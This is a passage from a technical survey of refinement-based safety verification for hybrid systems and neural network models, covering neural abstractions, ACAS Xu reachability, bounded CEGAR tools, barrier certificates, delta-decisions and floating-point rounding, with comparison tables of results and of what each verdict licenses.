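Abate and colleagues report times and success rates for their loop but not the number of rounds. We can derive a rough upper limit if we assume that neither $f$ nor any network the learner proposes stretches distances by more than a factor $K$, and that the learner always brings the error at every sample point down to $\varepsilon/2$.

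When the solver finds a new counterexample, the error there is above $\varepsilon$, while at every earlier sample it is at most $\varepsilon/2$. The error can change by at most $2K$ per unit of distance, so the new point is more than $\varepsilon/(4K)$ away from all earlier ones. In a unit cube with $d$ variables there is room for only about

$$\left(\frac{4K}{\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

such points, so the loop must stop. With $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is 1,600 rounds for two variables and about four billion for six. It grows with the dimension in the same way as the number of cells in a grid.

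Training by gradient descent does not guarantee either assumption, and the systems with roots violate the first. The actual loops were certainly much shorter than the limit. In the water-tank example, the solver took about a millisecond in total.

Abate and colleagues tested reliability by repeating each experiment with ten random starting points. A run succeeded if it certified an error of at most 0.5 within 300 seconds. On the exponential system, five of the ten runs succeeded with networks of 10 neurons, nine with 20 neurons, and all ten with two layers of 20. All runs on the other systems succeeded.

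### Abstracting a neural ODE

In these experiments the system was a known equation, and the network was only a tool. Edwards and colleagues also apply the method to a trained model. They train a neural ODE with three hidden layers of tanh neurons on data from a two-variable system, then build smaller networks that imitate it with a certified error. Each kind of small network ran ten times:

| Small network | Neurons | Modes | Certified error | Total time |
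|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | 20 | 33–86 | 1.59–2.12 | 36–105 s |
| Piecewise affine (ReLU) | 5 | 4–7 | 0.20 | 17–19 s |
| Sigmoid | 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 120–138 s |

Flow\* took 205 seconds on the original neural ODE. With five ReLU neurons, computing the reachable states for one second of motion took about 0.04 seconds, and certifying the error took 13 to 14 seconds. The piecewise constant networks needed about ten times as many modes and were still much less accurate.

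Of these experiments, this one comes closest to verifying a neural dynamics model, but it did not prove safety. Edwards and colleagues calculated which states the model can reach within one second, but they did not choose any bad states because they considered any choice arbitrary. A safety proof would also have to allow for a disturbance of up to 0.20 in the rate of change at every moment.

Their largest example has six variables, 16 neurons and 11 to 25 modes. Its equations are almost separate, since five of the variables evolve independently and the sixth follows the average of all six. Three of the ten runs exceeded the 30-minute limit, and certification took between 17 seconds and 27 minutes in the runs that finished.

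### Loops that learn an automaton or change the controller

In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used refinement to extract finite automata from recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. They built on L\*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton by asking whether the target accepts a particular string and whether a proposed automaton is correct. They answer the first question by running the network. For the second, they build another automaton from a coarse partition of the network's internal states and search for a string on which it disagrees with the proposed automaton.

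When the proposed automaton and the partition disagree on a string, the method runs the network on that string. If the automaton is wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample and proposes a better automaton. If the partition is wrong, the method splits one of its cells. The partition therefore becomes finer only where it has caused an error, which avoids the large fixed grids of older extraction methods.

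The loop may not end, since a network need not behave like any finite automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav therefore set a time limit and keep the last automaton that L\* proposed. Even when the two automata agree, this does not prove that the network behaves the same way. The partition's transitions are computed from one sample state in each cell, and other states in that cell can behave differently, as in the tent-shaped network with eight cells.

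*Trainify*, a 2022 paper by Peng Jin and colleagues, refines its abstraction while training a neural network controller. It divides the states into boxes and gives the network the box instead of the exact state, so the network picks the same action everywhere in a box. A model checker then searches for violations. If it finds one, the method splits boxes and trains the controller again.

The network gives one action per box, so the checker never has to analyse the network's weights. But this loop can also finish by producing a different controller, which a loop that verifies a fixed model cannot do, so its round counts would be weak evidence of how hard an existing network is to verify.

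No published work seems to report how many rounds a refinement loop took on a learned dynamics model. Recent work reports other measures, such as the number of cells and the GPU-hours that Akinwande and colleagues give for their braking system.

### The figures side by side

| System | Dimension | Rounds | States at the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | | | |
| Lock program | two 32-bit integers and a lock | 1 | 2 conditions | safe |
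| Program of Jhala and McMillan, typical refinement | 4 integers | no end | up to 14,762 per location after 10 rounds | never finishes |
| CPAchecker on reachability tasks, 2026 | varies | – | – | 8,053 of 14,375 solved |
| **Hybrid systems** | | | | |
| Car and canal, whole paths | 3 variables | 3 | 12 | safe |
| Cruise control, whole paths | 3 variables | 46 | 29 | safe |
| Cruise control, fragments first | 3 variables | 10 | 15 | safe |
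| Two robots, HARE | 4 variables | 5 | 72 modes | safe |
| Five aircraft, HARE | 5 variables | 4 | 8,000 modes | safe |
| Three-mode example, Bogomolov and colleagues | 2 variables | 2 | 3 polyhedra | safe |
| Spiral, octagons only | 2 variables | no end | – | never finishes |
| **Neural models** | | | | |
| Jet engine, neural abstraction | 2 variables | – | 8 modes | safe for 1.5 time units |
| Steam governor, neural abstraction | 3 variables | – | 29 modes | safe for 2 time units |
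| Neural ODE, ReLU abstraction | 2 variables | – | 4–7 modes | reachable states for 1 s |
| Six-variable water tank, ReLU abstraction | 6 variables | – | 11–25 modes | 7 of 10 runs finished |
| Braking system, Akinwande and colleagues | 2 variables | fixed depth | 10,000 starting cells | 6,536 verified, 3,464 falsified |

Hybrid systems need few rounds and few states, and nearly every run succeeds. This may not mean they are easier than software, because the columns measure different things in different rows.

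A round of Clarke and colleagues' loop removes one counterexample and may delete only a single arrow. A round of HARE includes a complete HyTech run on an automaton with continuous variables. A round of the learn-and-check loop trains the network for a while and then searches for the largest errors, and it may make the network worse in places where it was good before.

The states are not comparable either. Each of HARE's 72 modes, like each of the eight modes for the jet engine, contains infinitely many states that change continuously, and a tool has to analyze that motion. An abstract state in a grid or a software model has no such internal motion. Replacing the eight jet engine modes with a finite graph would take many more cells.

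The "safe" verdicts also differ in scope, since those for software and hybrid systems hold for all time and those for the neural abstractions hold for at most two time units.

Selection also affects the published results. Researchers who work on hybrid and neural systems mostly choose their own examples, and a system on which a new method fails is unlikely to appear in the paper. The software competition, by contrast, uses a fixed set of tasks and publishes the failures.

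Edwards and colleagues report that in their main experiments they started four attempts in parallel and kept the first to succeed. Their averages leave out the runs that timed out. In a separate test, they ran single attempts on a two-variable system with roots, and three of ten succeeded. After they added a step that tightens the error bound in each mode, six of ten did. If the attempts are independent, a method that succeeds 60% of the time succeeds about 97% of the time with four tries.

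Round counts for hybrid and neural models are also low partly because successor checks are slow. In the car example, each polyhedral computation took about 37 seconds on a 2003 computer when the loop used no other method. CPAchecker, on much newer machines, averages 67 seconds of processor time for an entire solved task. At 37 seconds per successor set, a loop can compute only 24 sets within the competition's 15-minute limit. A software tool can go through hundreds of rounds before anyone concludes that it is diverging, but an experimenter working on a hybrid or neural model may run out of time after a few dozen.

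## What is given up by stopping at a time horizon or a precision limit?

An experimenter who stops a refinement loop early, or builds a limit into it, gets an answer to a narrower question than the original. The limit may be a number of steps, a tolerance, a minimum cell size or a time budget, and each weakens the answers "safe" and "unsafe" differently.

### Checking only the first T steps

With a horizon of $T$ steps, the question is whether any run enters a bad state within its first $T$ steps, rather than whether any run ever enters one. For a ReLU network, a program can always answer the bounded question, although the problem is NP-complete.

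A violation within the horizon also disproves safety for all time, but a system that is safe for $T$ steps may fail at the next one. For example, under the map $x \mapsto \min(2x, 1)$, with initial state $10^{-6}$ and bad state 1, the state is only about 0.52 after 19 steps. A check with $T = 19$ correctly returns "safe", but the state reaches 1 on step 20.

A horizon also doesn't stop the computed sets from growing. Errors compound from step to step, as the cell-counting formula showed, and some of the growth comes only from the shape of the enclosures. Suppose each step rotates the plane by 63.4 degrees, starting from a square of width 0.01 around the point (1, 0). The true set is a tilted square that never grows. If a program encloses the set in an upright box after every step, the box becomes $3/\sqrt5 \approx 1.34$ times as wide each time. It is 0.19 wide after 10 steps and 3.6 wide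 after 20. After 24 steps it contains the bad state (3, 3), although no run from the square comes within 3 units of that point.

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) had to contain this growth on a neural version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, one of five ReLU networks picks one of five turn rates for the aircraft. The networks are the controller, and the dynamics model consists of ordinary equations. An intruder aircraft appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight, and a collision occurs if it comes within 500 feet.

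The intruder's possible initial positions form a circle around the aircraft. A single box containing the circle would also contain its centre, where the two collide, so Clavière and colleagues divide the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's heading into 316 intervals, which gives 198,764 starting cells. They follow each cell for up to 20 seconds, using ten small boxes per second instead of one large one. Since an enclosure may allow all five commands at every step, the number of boxes could grow to $5^{20}$, or about $10^{14}$. Whenever there are more than five, the program merges the closest ones that share a command. Merging keeps the result sound but loosens the enclosure.

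If the program can't prove a cell safe, it splits the cell into eight and tries again, to a maximum depth of two. After 12 days on a 24-core machine, it had proved 90.3% of the initial states safe. The remaining 9.7% may or may not lead to a collision. The program proved about 75% of states safe when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, compared with 85% to 100% for other directions.

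The 20-second horizon gives up almost nothing here. The program accepts a cell only if its boxes avoid a collision and all leave the 8,000-foot circle before the horizon, which ends the encounter. The proof covers everything that happens until then, assuming that both aircraft keep their speed and altitude and the intruder doesn't turn. A horizon is harmless when the program also proves that every run ends before it, but a walking robot's run has no such end.

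An analysis that checks the state only at separate instants can also miss what happens between them. Clavière and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu was not fully sound for this reason. In their model the aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second. If they meet head-on, the intruder crosses the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than 0.8 seconds, so a check once a second could miss the collision.

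Researchers compare tools for such systems every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the category for neural network controllers, in which five tools took on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the following year. Two long-standing benchmarks in this series illustrate the time horizons. In one, tools check whether a car with a neural cruise controller avoids a collision for 5 seconds after the car in front brakes. In the other, they check whether a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight, stays within fixed limits for 20 seconds.

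### A refinement loop with a bound on jumps

On a hybrid system, a bound on jumps between modes makes the refinement loop itself finite. Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025), in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*, use such a bound for systems made of several components, such as objects that move over separate grids and sometimes have to change squares together. In each mode, a component follows an affine differential equation. Combining the components into one automaton multiplies their modes, so five objects on 3 × 3 grids have $9^5 = 59{,}049$ combined modes. The loop avoids building that automaton:

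1. A SAT solver, which finds true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, looks for a sequence of at most $k$ jumps from the initial modes to the bad ones. It ignores the continuous motion, so the sequence is a counterexample in the abstraction.
2. The tool encloses the states that runs can reach along this sequence. In each mode it follows the motion for a fixed length of time, the local time horizon, and keeps only the states that satisfy the condition for the next jump.
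3. If no state is left at some jump, the counterexample is spurious. The tool excludes it, along with every other sequence that begins the same way, and returns to the first step.
4. If the enclosure meets the bad states, the tool stops with "unknown". If the SAT solver finds no more sequences, the tool answers "safe".

The loop always ends because there are finitely many sequences of at most $k$ jumps. The SAT solver reduces the number of sequences by letting independent components jump at the same moment, so one sequence represents many orderings. In an example with three components and 216 combined modes, 14 orderings of up to five jumps reduce to two sequences, and the tool has to compute reachable states in only about ten combined modes for each sequence.

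The tool returns "unknown" instead of "unsafe" because its enclosures may be too large. An exact test of a sequence would need formulas with exponentials, for which satisfiability is undecidable. In the results tables of Kundu and colleagues, however, "unsafe" means only that the enclosure intersected the bad states. Their earlier tool, SAT-Reach, also searches for an actual violating run by joining pieces of trajectories.

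They compared the new tool, SAT-Reach-C, with several others, including SpaceEx and dReach, a tool for nonlinear hybrid systems. Each run had 20 minutes and 16 GB of memory:

| System | Combined modes | Jumps allowed | Result | SAT-Reach-C | SpaceEx | dReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five objects, 3 × 3 grids | 59,049 | 10 | safe | 60.7 s | timeout | out of memory |
| Five objects, 3 × 3 grids | 59,049 | 15 | enclosure met bad states | 3.4 s | timeout | out of memory |
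| Two objects, 25 × 25 grids | 390,625 | 8 | safe | 299 s | timeout | out of memory |
| Reactor with 10 control rods | 649,539 | 30 | safe | 6.4 s | 0.1 s | out of memory |
| Data network with 8 stations | 1,679,616 | 30 | safe | 0.7 s | 0.01 s | timeout |
| Oscillator with 64 filters | 4 | 3 | enclosure met bad states | 22.7 s | 3.0 s | error |

The method helps most when there are many combined modes and few of them lie on a path to the bad states. It has nothing to skip on the oscillator, which has 66 variables but only four modes. On another problem, with two objects on 25 × 25 grids, reusing reachable sets that different sequences share reduced the number of reachable-set computations from 10,528 to 1,532 and the time from 51 minutes to 11.

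These "safe" verdicts cover only runs that stay within the jump bound and never remain in one mode for longer than the local time horizon (20 time units for the grids). The bound counts the jumps of all components together, so ten jumps among five objects average two each.

A ReLU neural ODE is also an affine hybrid system, with one mode for each activation region, but it would gain little from this method. Kundu and colleagues assume that the components share no variables, but the neurons of a fully connected network all depend on the same state, so the whole network would be a single component. Each crossing between regions would also count as a jump, so a model with many small regions could reach a bound of 30 jumps in a very short time.

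### From T steps to all time

To extend a $T$-step result to all time, a program needs a set that every run has entered by step $T$, that contains no bad state and that no step leaves. Such a set is an inductive invariant for the rest of the run. For example, every run of the halving map $x \mapsto x/2$ that starts in $[1/2, 1]$ is in $[0, 1/16]$ after four steps. If the bad states are $x \le -0.1$, this interval contains none of them, and halving a number in it gives another number in it. Together with a check of the first four steps, this proves that every run is safe forever.

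Checking a longer time horizon may never be enough to prove safety for all time. HyComp, one of the tools that Kundu and colleagues discuss, also uses k-induction to try to prove that any $k$ consecutive safe states are followed by another safe state. If this proof succeeds and the first $k$ states of every run are safe, every run stays safe.

k-induction fails for every $k$ on the one-neuron network from the first section, $N(x) = 1.2 + 4\max(0, x - 1.5)$, with bad states $x \ge 2$. The state 1.6 maps to itself, and each step multiplies the distance of a nearby state from 1.6 by 4. A sequence of states that starts slightly above 1.6 can therefore stay safe for any number of steps and then become bad. Real runs stay at 1.2, but k-induction considers all states, including those that runs never reach. The proof needs the fact that real runs stay below 1.5. The set $[0, 1.5]$ is an invariant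 because the network maps all of it to 1.2.

A barrier certificate, the alternative to grids mentioned earlier, uses a function $B$ instead of a set. Its three conditions are:

- $B(x) \le 0$ at every initial state.
- $B(x) > 0$ at every bad state.
- $B(N(x)) \le B(x)$ at every state.

A run then starts with $B$ at most 0, and $B$ never rises, so the run can't enter a bad state, where $B$ is positive. For a neural ODE, the condition that $B$ never rises becomes $\nabla B(x) \cdot N(x) \le 0$, so $B$ doesn't increase in the direction the state is moving.

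The certificate can itself be a neural network. For the one-neuron network, two ReLU neurons are enough:

$$B(x) = 10\max(0,\; x - 1.5) - 10\max(0,\; x - 1.6)$$

This function is 0 up to 1.5, rises to 1 at 1.6 and stays there. Below 1.5 the network sends the state to 1.2, where $B$ is still 0. Between 1.5 and 1.6 it moves the state down, so $B$ falls. From 1.6 onwards $B$ is at its maximum, so it can't rise. All three conditions hold, so the network is safe for all time.

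A learn-and-check loop can find such a function automatically. Suppose the learner first proposes a function that rises from 0 at 1.5 to 1 at 1.8. The checker finds the state 1.7, which the network sends to 2.0, so $B$ increases from 0.67 to 1. The learner adds this pair of states to its training data and tries a steeper rise. Abate calls the result a neural proof, which consists of a proof rule that lists the conditions and a certificate that meets them. As in the loop that trains neural abstractions, a solver checks every state, so poor training can't make the proof unsound.

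Abate stresses that the existence of a certificate is usually sufficient for a property to hold, and that researchers still have to show when it is also necessary. A certificate condition may be too strict for the system. For example, the condition $B(N(x)) \le B(x)$ rules out $B(x) = x - 1.5$, because this function rises when the state goes from 0 to 1.2. The function works if the condition requires only that $B$ stay at or below 0 once it is there.

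### Answers with a tolerance

Edmund Clarke, who worked on the example of the car and the canal, also helped to develop a way of giving up precision without giving up proofs of safety. He, Sicun Gao and Jeremy Avigad introduced delta-decisions in 2012. To check safety up to a horizon, a program writes down constraints whose solutions are exactly the violating runs. It then chooses a small number $\delta > 0$ and loosens every constraint by $\delta$, so that $t \ge 0$ becomes $t \ge -\delta$ and an equation only has to hold to within $\delta$. The solver returns one of two answers:

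- **No solution.** The original constraints have no solution. This answer is exact.
- **Delta-solution.** The loosened constraints have a solution. The original ones may or may not.

If the original constraints have no solution but the loosened ones do, either answer is correct. This freedom makes the problem decidable. Gao, Avigad and Clarke proved that an algorithm can always return a correct answer if all variables have bounded ranges and a program can calculate the functions in the constraints to any precision. Exponentials, sines and the solutions of many differential equations can be calculated this way, so the method covers tanh networks and neural ODEs and does not depend on the open question about exponentials.

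Their solver, dReal, starts with a box that contains all possible values of the variables. It uses interval arithmetic to cut away parts that cannot contain a solution and halves what is left. It stops when no box remains or when it finds one so small that the constraints hold to within $\delta$ on it. This procedure is itself a refinement loop with a precision limit. dReach applies dReal to hybrid systems by writing out all runs with a bounded number of jumps. Kundu and colleagues ran dReach with the default value, $\delta = 0.001$.

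Let the halving map start in $[1/2, 1]$ with bad states $x \le 0$, and let $\delta = 0.01$. Write the state after $k$ steps directly as $x_0/2^k$ and loosen only the test for a bad state. The solver then has to decide whether some $x_0$ satisfies

$$\frac{x_0}{2^k} \le 0.01$$

The smallest possible state after $k$ steps is $1/2^{k+1}$. At step 5 this is $1/64 \approx 0.016$, so through step 5 the loosened constraint has no solution and the solver must return "no solution". At step 6 it is $1/128 \approx 0.008$, and from then on the solver may return a delta-solution even though the system is safe.

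A smaller $\delta$ only postpones this. With $\delta = 0.001$, the guarantee lasts until step 8, and a 30-step guarantee requires $\delta$ below $5 \times 10^{-10}$. If the bad states begin at $-0.1$ instead, the loosened test with $\delta = 0.01$ has no solution at any step.

The guarantee also depends on how an engineer writes the constraints. If the formula contains a separate equation for each step, as a formula for a neural network usually does, and the solver loosens those as well, the state can fall by an extra 0.01 at every step and the guarantee lasts only until step 4. Writing the test as $1000x \le 0$ extends the original guarantee to step 15, because loosening this constraint by 0.01 moves the boundary by only 0.00001. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only with the units of each constraint.

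For safety, the useful answer is "no solution", which is exact and means that no run within the horizon enters a bad state. A planner checking whether a robot can reach its goal needs a "yes", which holds only for the loosened problem, although a "no" is still exact. Abou El Wafa and Platzer avoid the tolerance by keeping the exact meaning of each formula and leaving borderline cases undecided. In their logic, $x > 0$ is robustly true at $x = 1$, robustly false at $x = -1$ and undetermined at $x = 0$.

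Delta-decisions also suit the checker in a learn-and-check loop, since the checker has to prove that no state violates the certificate's conditions. But the conditions must hold with some slack. The two-neuron certificate above is exactly 0 on all of $[0, 1.5]$, so with any loosening the solver can report possible violations there. The invariant $[0, 1.5]$ has enough slack for $\delta = 0.01$. A violation of the loosened condition would be a state up to 1.51 that the network sends to at least 1.49, but the network sends all these states to 1.24 or below, so the solver must return "no solution".

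### A smallest cell, a number of rounds, a time budget

A loop can also have a minimum cell width, below which it does not split cells. If it finds a path to a bad state and every cell on that path has reached the minimum width, it stops with "unknown". The surviving path still puts an upper limit on the robustness margin, if there is one, as in any unfinished refinement run.

In that case, Clarke and colleagues advise redesigning the system to widen the margin, and a small change may be enough. If a controller adds 0.05 to each step of the halving map, so that $x$ becomes $x/2 + 0.05$, every run settles towards 0.1 and never falls below it. For $\delta = 0.01$, no delta-solutions then remain at any step, even if the solver also loosens the equations. Abate describes methods that synthesise a controller together with its certificate, so the redesign becomes part of the search.

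The advice assumes tight enclosures. In the rotation example, the upright box reached the bad state after 24 steps although the true runs were 3 units away, and moving the bad state slightly further out would have gained only a step or two. Smaller starting cells or enclosures that can tilt are worth trying before changing a controller. If the system models a machine that nobody can change, the engineer can instead keep the machine away from the unproved states. Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that switches to a more robust controller when the aircraft meets an intruder in a state without a safety proof.

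An "unknown" is least informative when it comes from a limit on rounds or computing time, because the loop may not have reached the difficult part. Nearly all the unresolved cells in the braking-system results were of this kind. Verdicts on finished cells remain valid, and the percentage of states proved is a useful summary as long as it isn't read as a probability. The 90.3% for ACAS Xu is the proved share of the possible initial positions and headings. It doesn't imply a 9.7% risk of collision or show that the system meets the aviation standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Clavière and colleagues quote.

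### The computer's own numbers

A deployed network computes with finite-precision numbers. If a model has four state variables and stores each as a 32-bit number, it has at most $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, states. A refinement loop that uses exact successor sets must eventually end on this finite system, because it can split cells only until each contains a single state. Every run must also repeat a state after at most $2^{128}$ steps. These bounds are too large to help in practice, since a program that checked a billion states per second would need about $10^{22}$ years to visit them all.

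Most verifiers therefore reason about the network as a function on the real numbers, and their proofs may not hold for the version that runs on a computer. For example, a run of the halving map from 1/2 never reaches 0 over the real numbers. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is $2^{-149}$, and half of it rounds to 0, so the run reaches $2^{-149}$ at step 148 and 0 at step 149. If 0 is the bad state, the proof over the real numbers is correct but the running program is unsafe. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many networks use to save memory, the run reaches 0 at step 24.

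Rounding can also make a system appear to settle when it does not. In real arithmetic, almost every run of the tent-shaped network $N(x) = 2x - 4\max(0, x - 1/2)$ keeps moving over the whole interval $[0,1]$. But each step uses up one binary digit of the state, and a 32-bit number between 1/2 and 1 has only 24 of them. Every run that starts from such a number reaches 0 within 25 steps and stays there. An exhaustive check of the 32-bit version could therefore prove that the state eventually comes to rest, which is false for almost every run of the real-valued model.

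A rounding error is a small disturbance at each step, so if the real-valued model is safe under disturbances of size $e$ and the rounding error of one step is always below $e$, the computed version is safe as well. With bad states at $x \le -0.1$, the halving map tolerates disturbances up to 0.05, while 32-bit rounding errors on $[-1,1]$ are below $10^{-7}$. With bad states at $x \le 0$ it tolerates none, which is why rounding could break the proof. For a large network, the error of one step combines the errors of thousands of additions and multiplications and can depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers, so a proof has to bound the error for every order that might occur.

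The verifier also rounds. A tool can protect its proofs by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding never makes its sets too small. Kundu and colleagues mention that iSAT-ODE, a bounded verifier for nonlinear hybrid systems, rounds outwards in this way. A tool without this protection could miss a violation by less than a rounding error and wrongly report "safe".

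### What each answer licenses

These limits often occur together. For instance, a dReach result comes with a bound on jumps, a tolerance and usually a timeout, so a "safe" result is subject to all the restrictions in the corresponding rows below.

| Cutoff | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the program found an invariant or certificate, or a confirmed violation) | No run of the model ever enters a bad state | A real run enters one | Nobody has found either, and the system may be safe or unsafe |
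| Horizon of $T$ steps | No run enters a bad state in its first $T$ steps. This extends to all time only if every run ends by then or has entered a safe invariant set | A real violation, whatever the horizon | The enclosure met a bad state, because of a violation or because it was too loose |
| Number of jumps and time in each mode | No run within both bounds enters a bad state | If the word means only that the enclosure met the bad states, the same as "unknown" | As for a horizon |
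| Tolerance $\delta$ | Exact, for the runs that the constraints describe | A violation of the loosened constraints, which may be spurious | The solver ran out of time or memory |
| Smallest cell width | Holds for all time, if no abstract path to a bad cell is left | Real only if the program confirmed it with exact sets, under-approximations or a reliable simulation | The system is unsafe, or its robustness margin is smaller than the widest cell on the path plus the successor error |
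| Number of rounds or time budget | Holds for the starting cells that the program finished | As for the smallest cell width | Nothing follows about unfinished cells |
| Real-number arithmetic in the proof | Holds for the real-valued model, and for the computed network if rounding errors stay below the robustness margin | Needs a repeat run in the arithmetic of the deployed network | Open for the computed network too |
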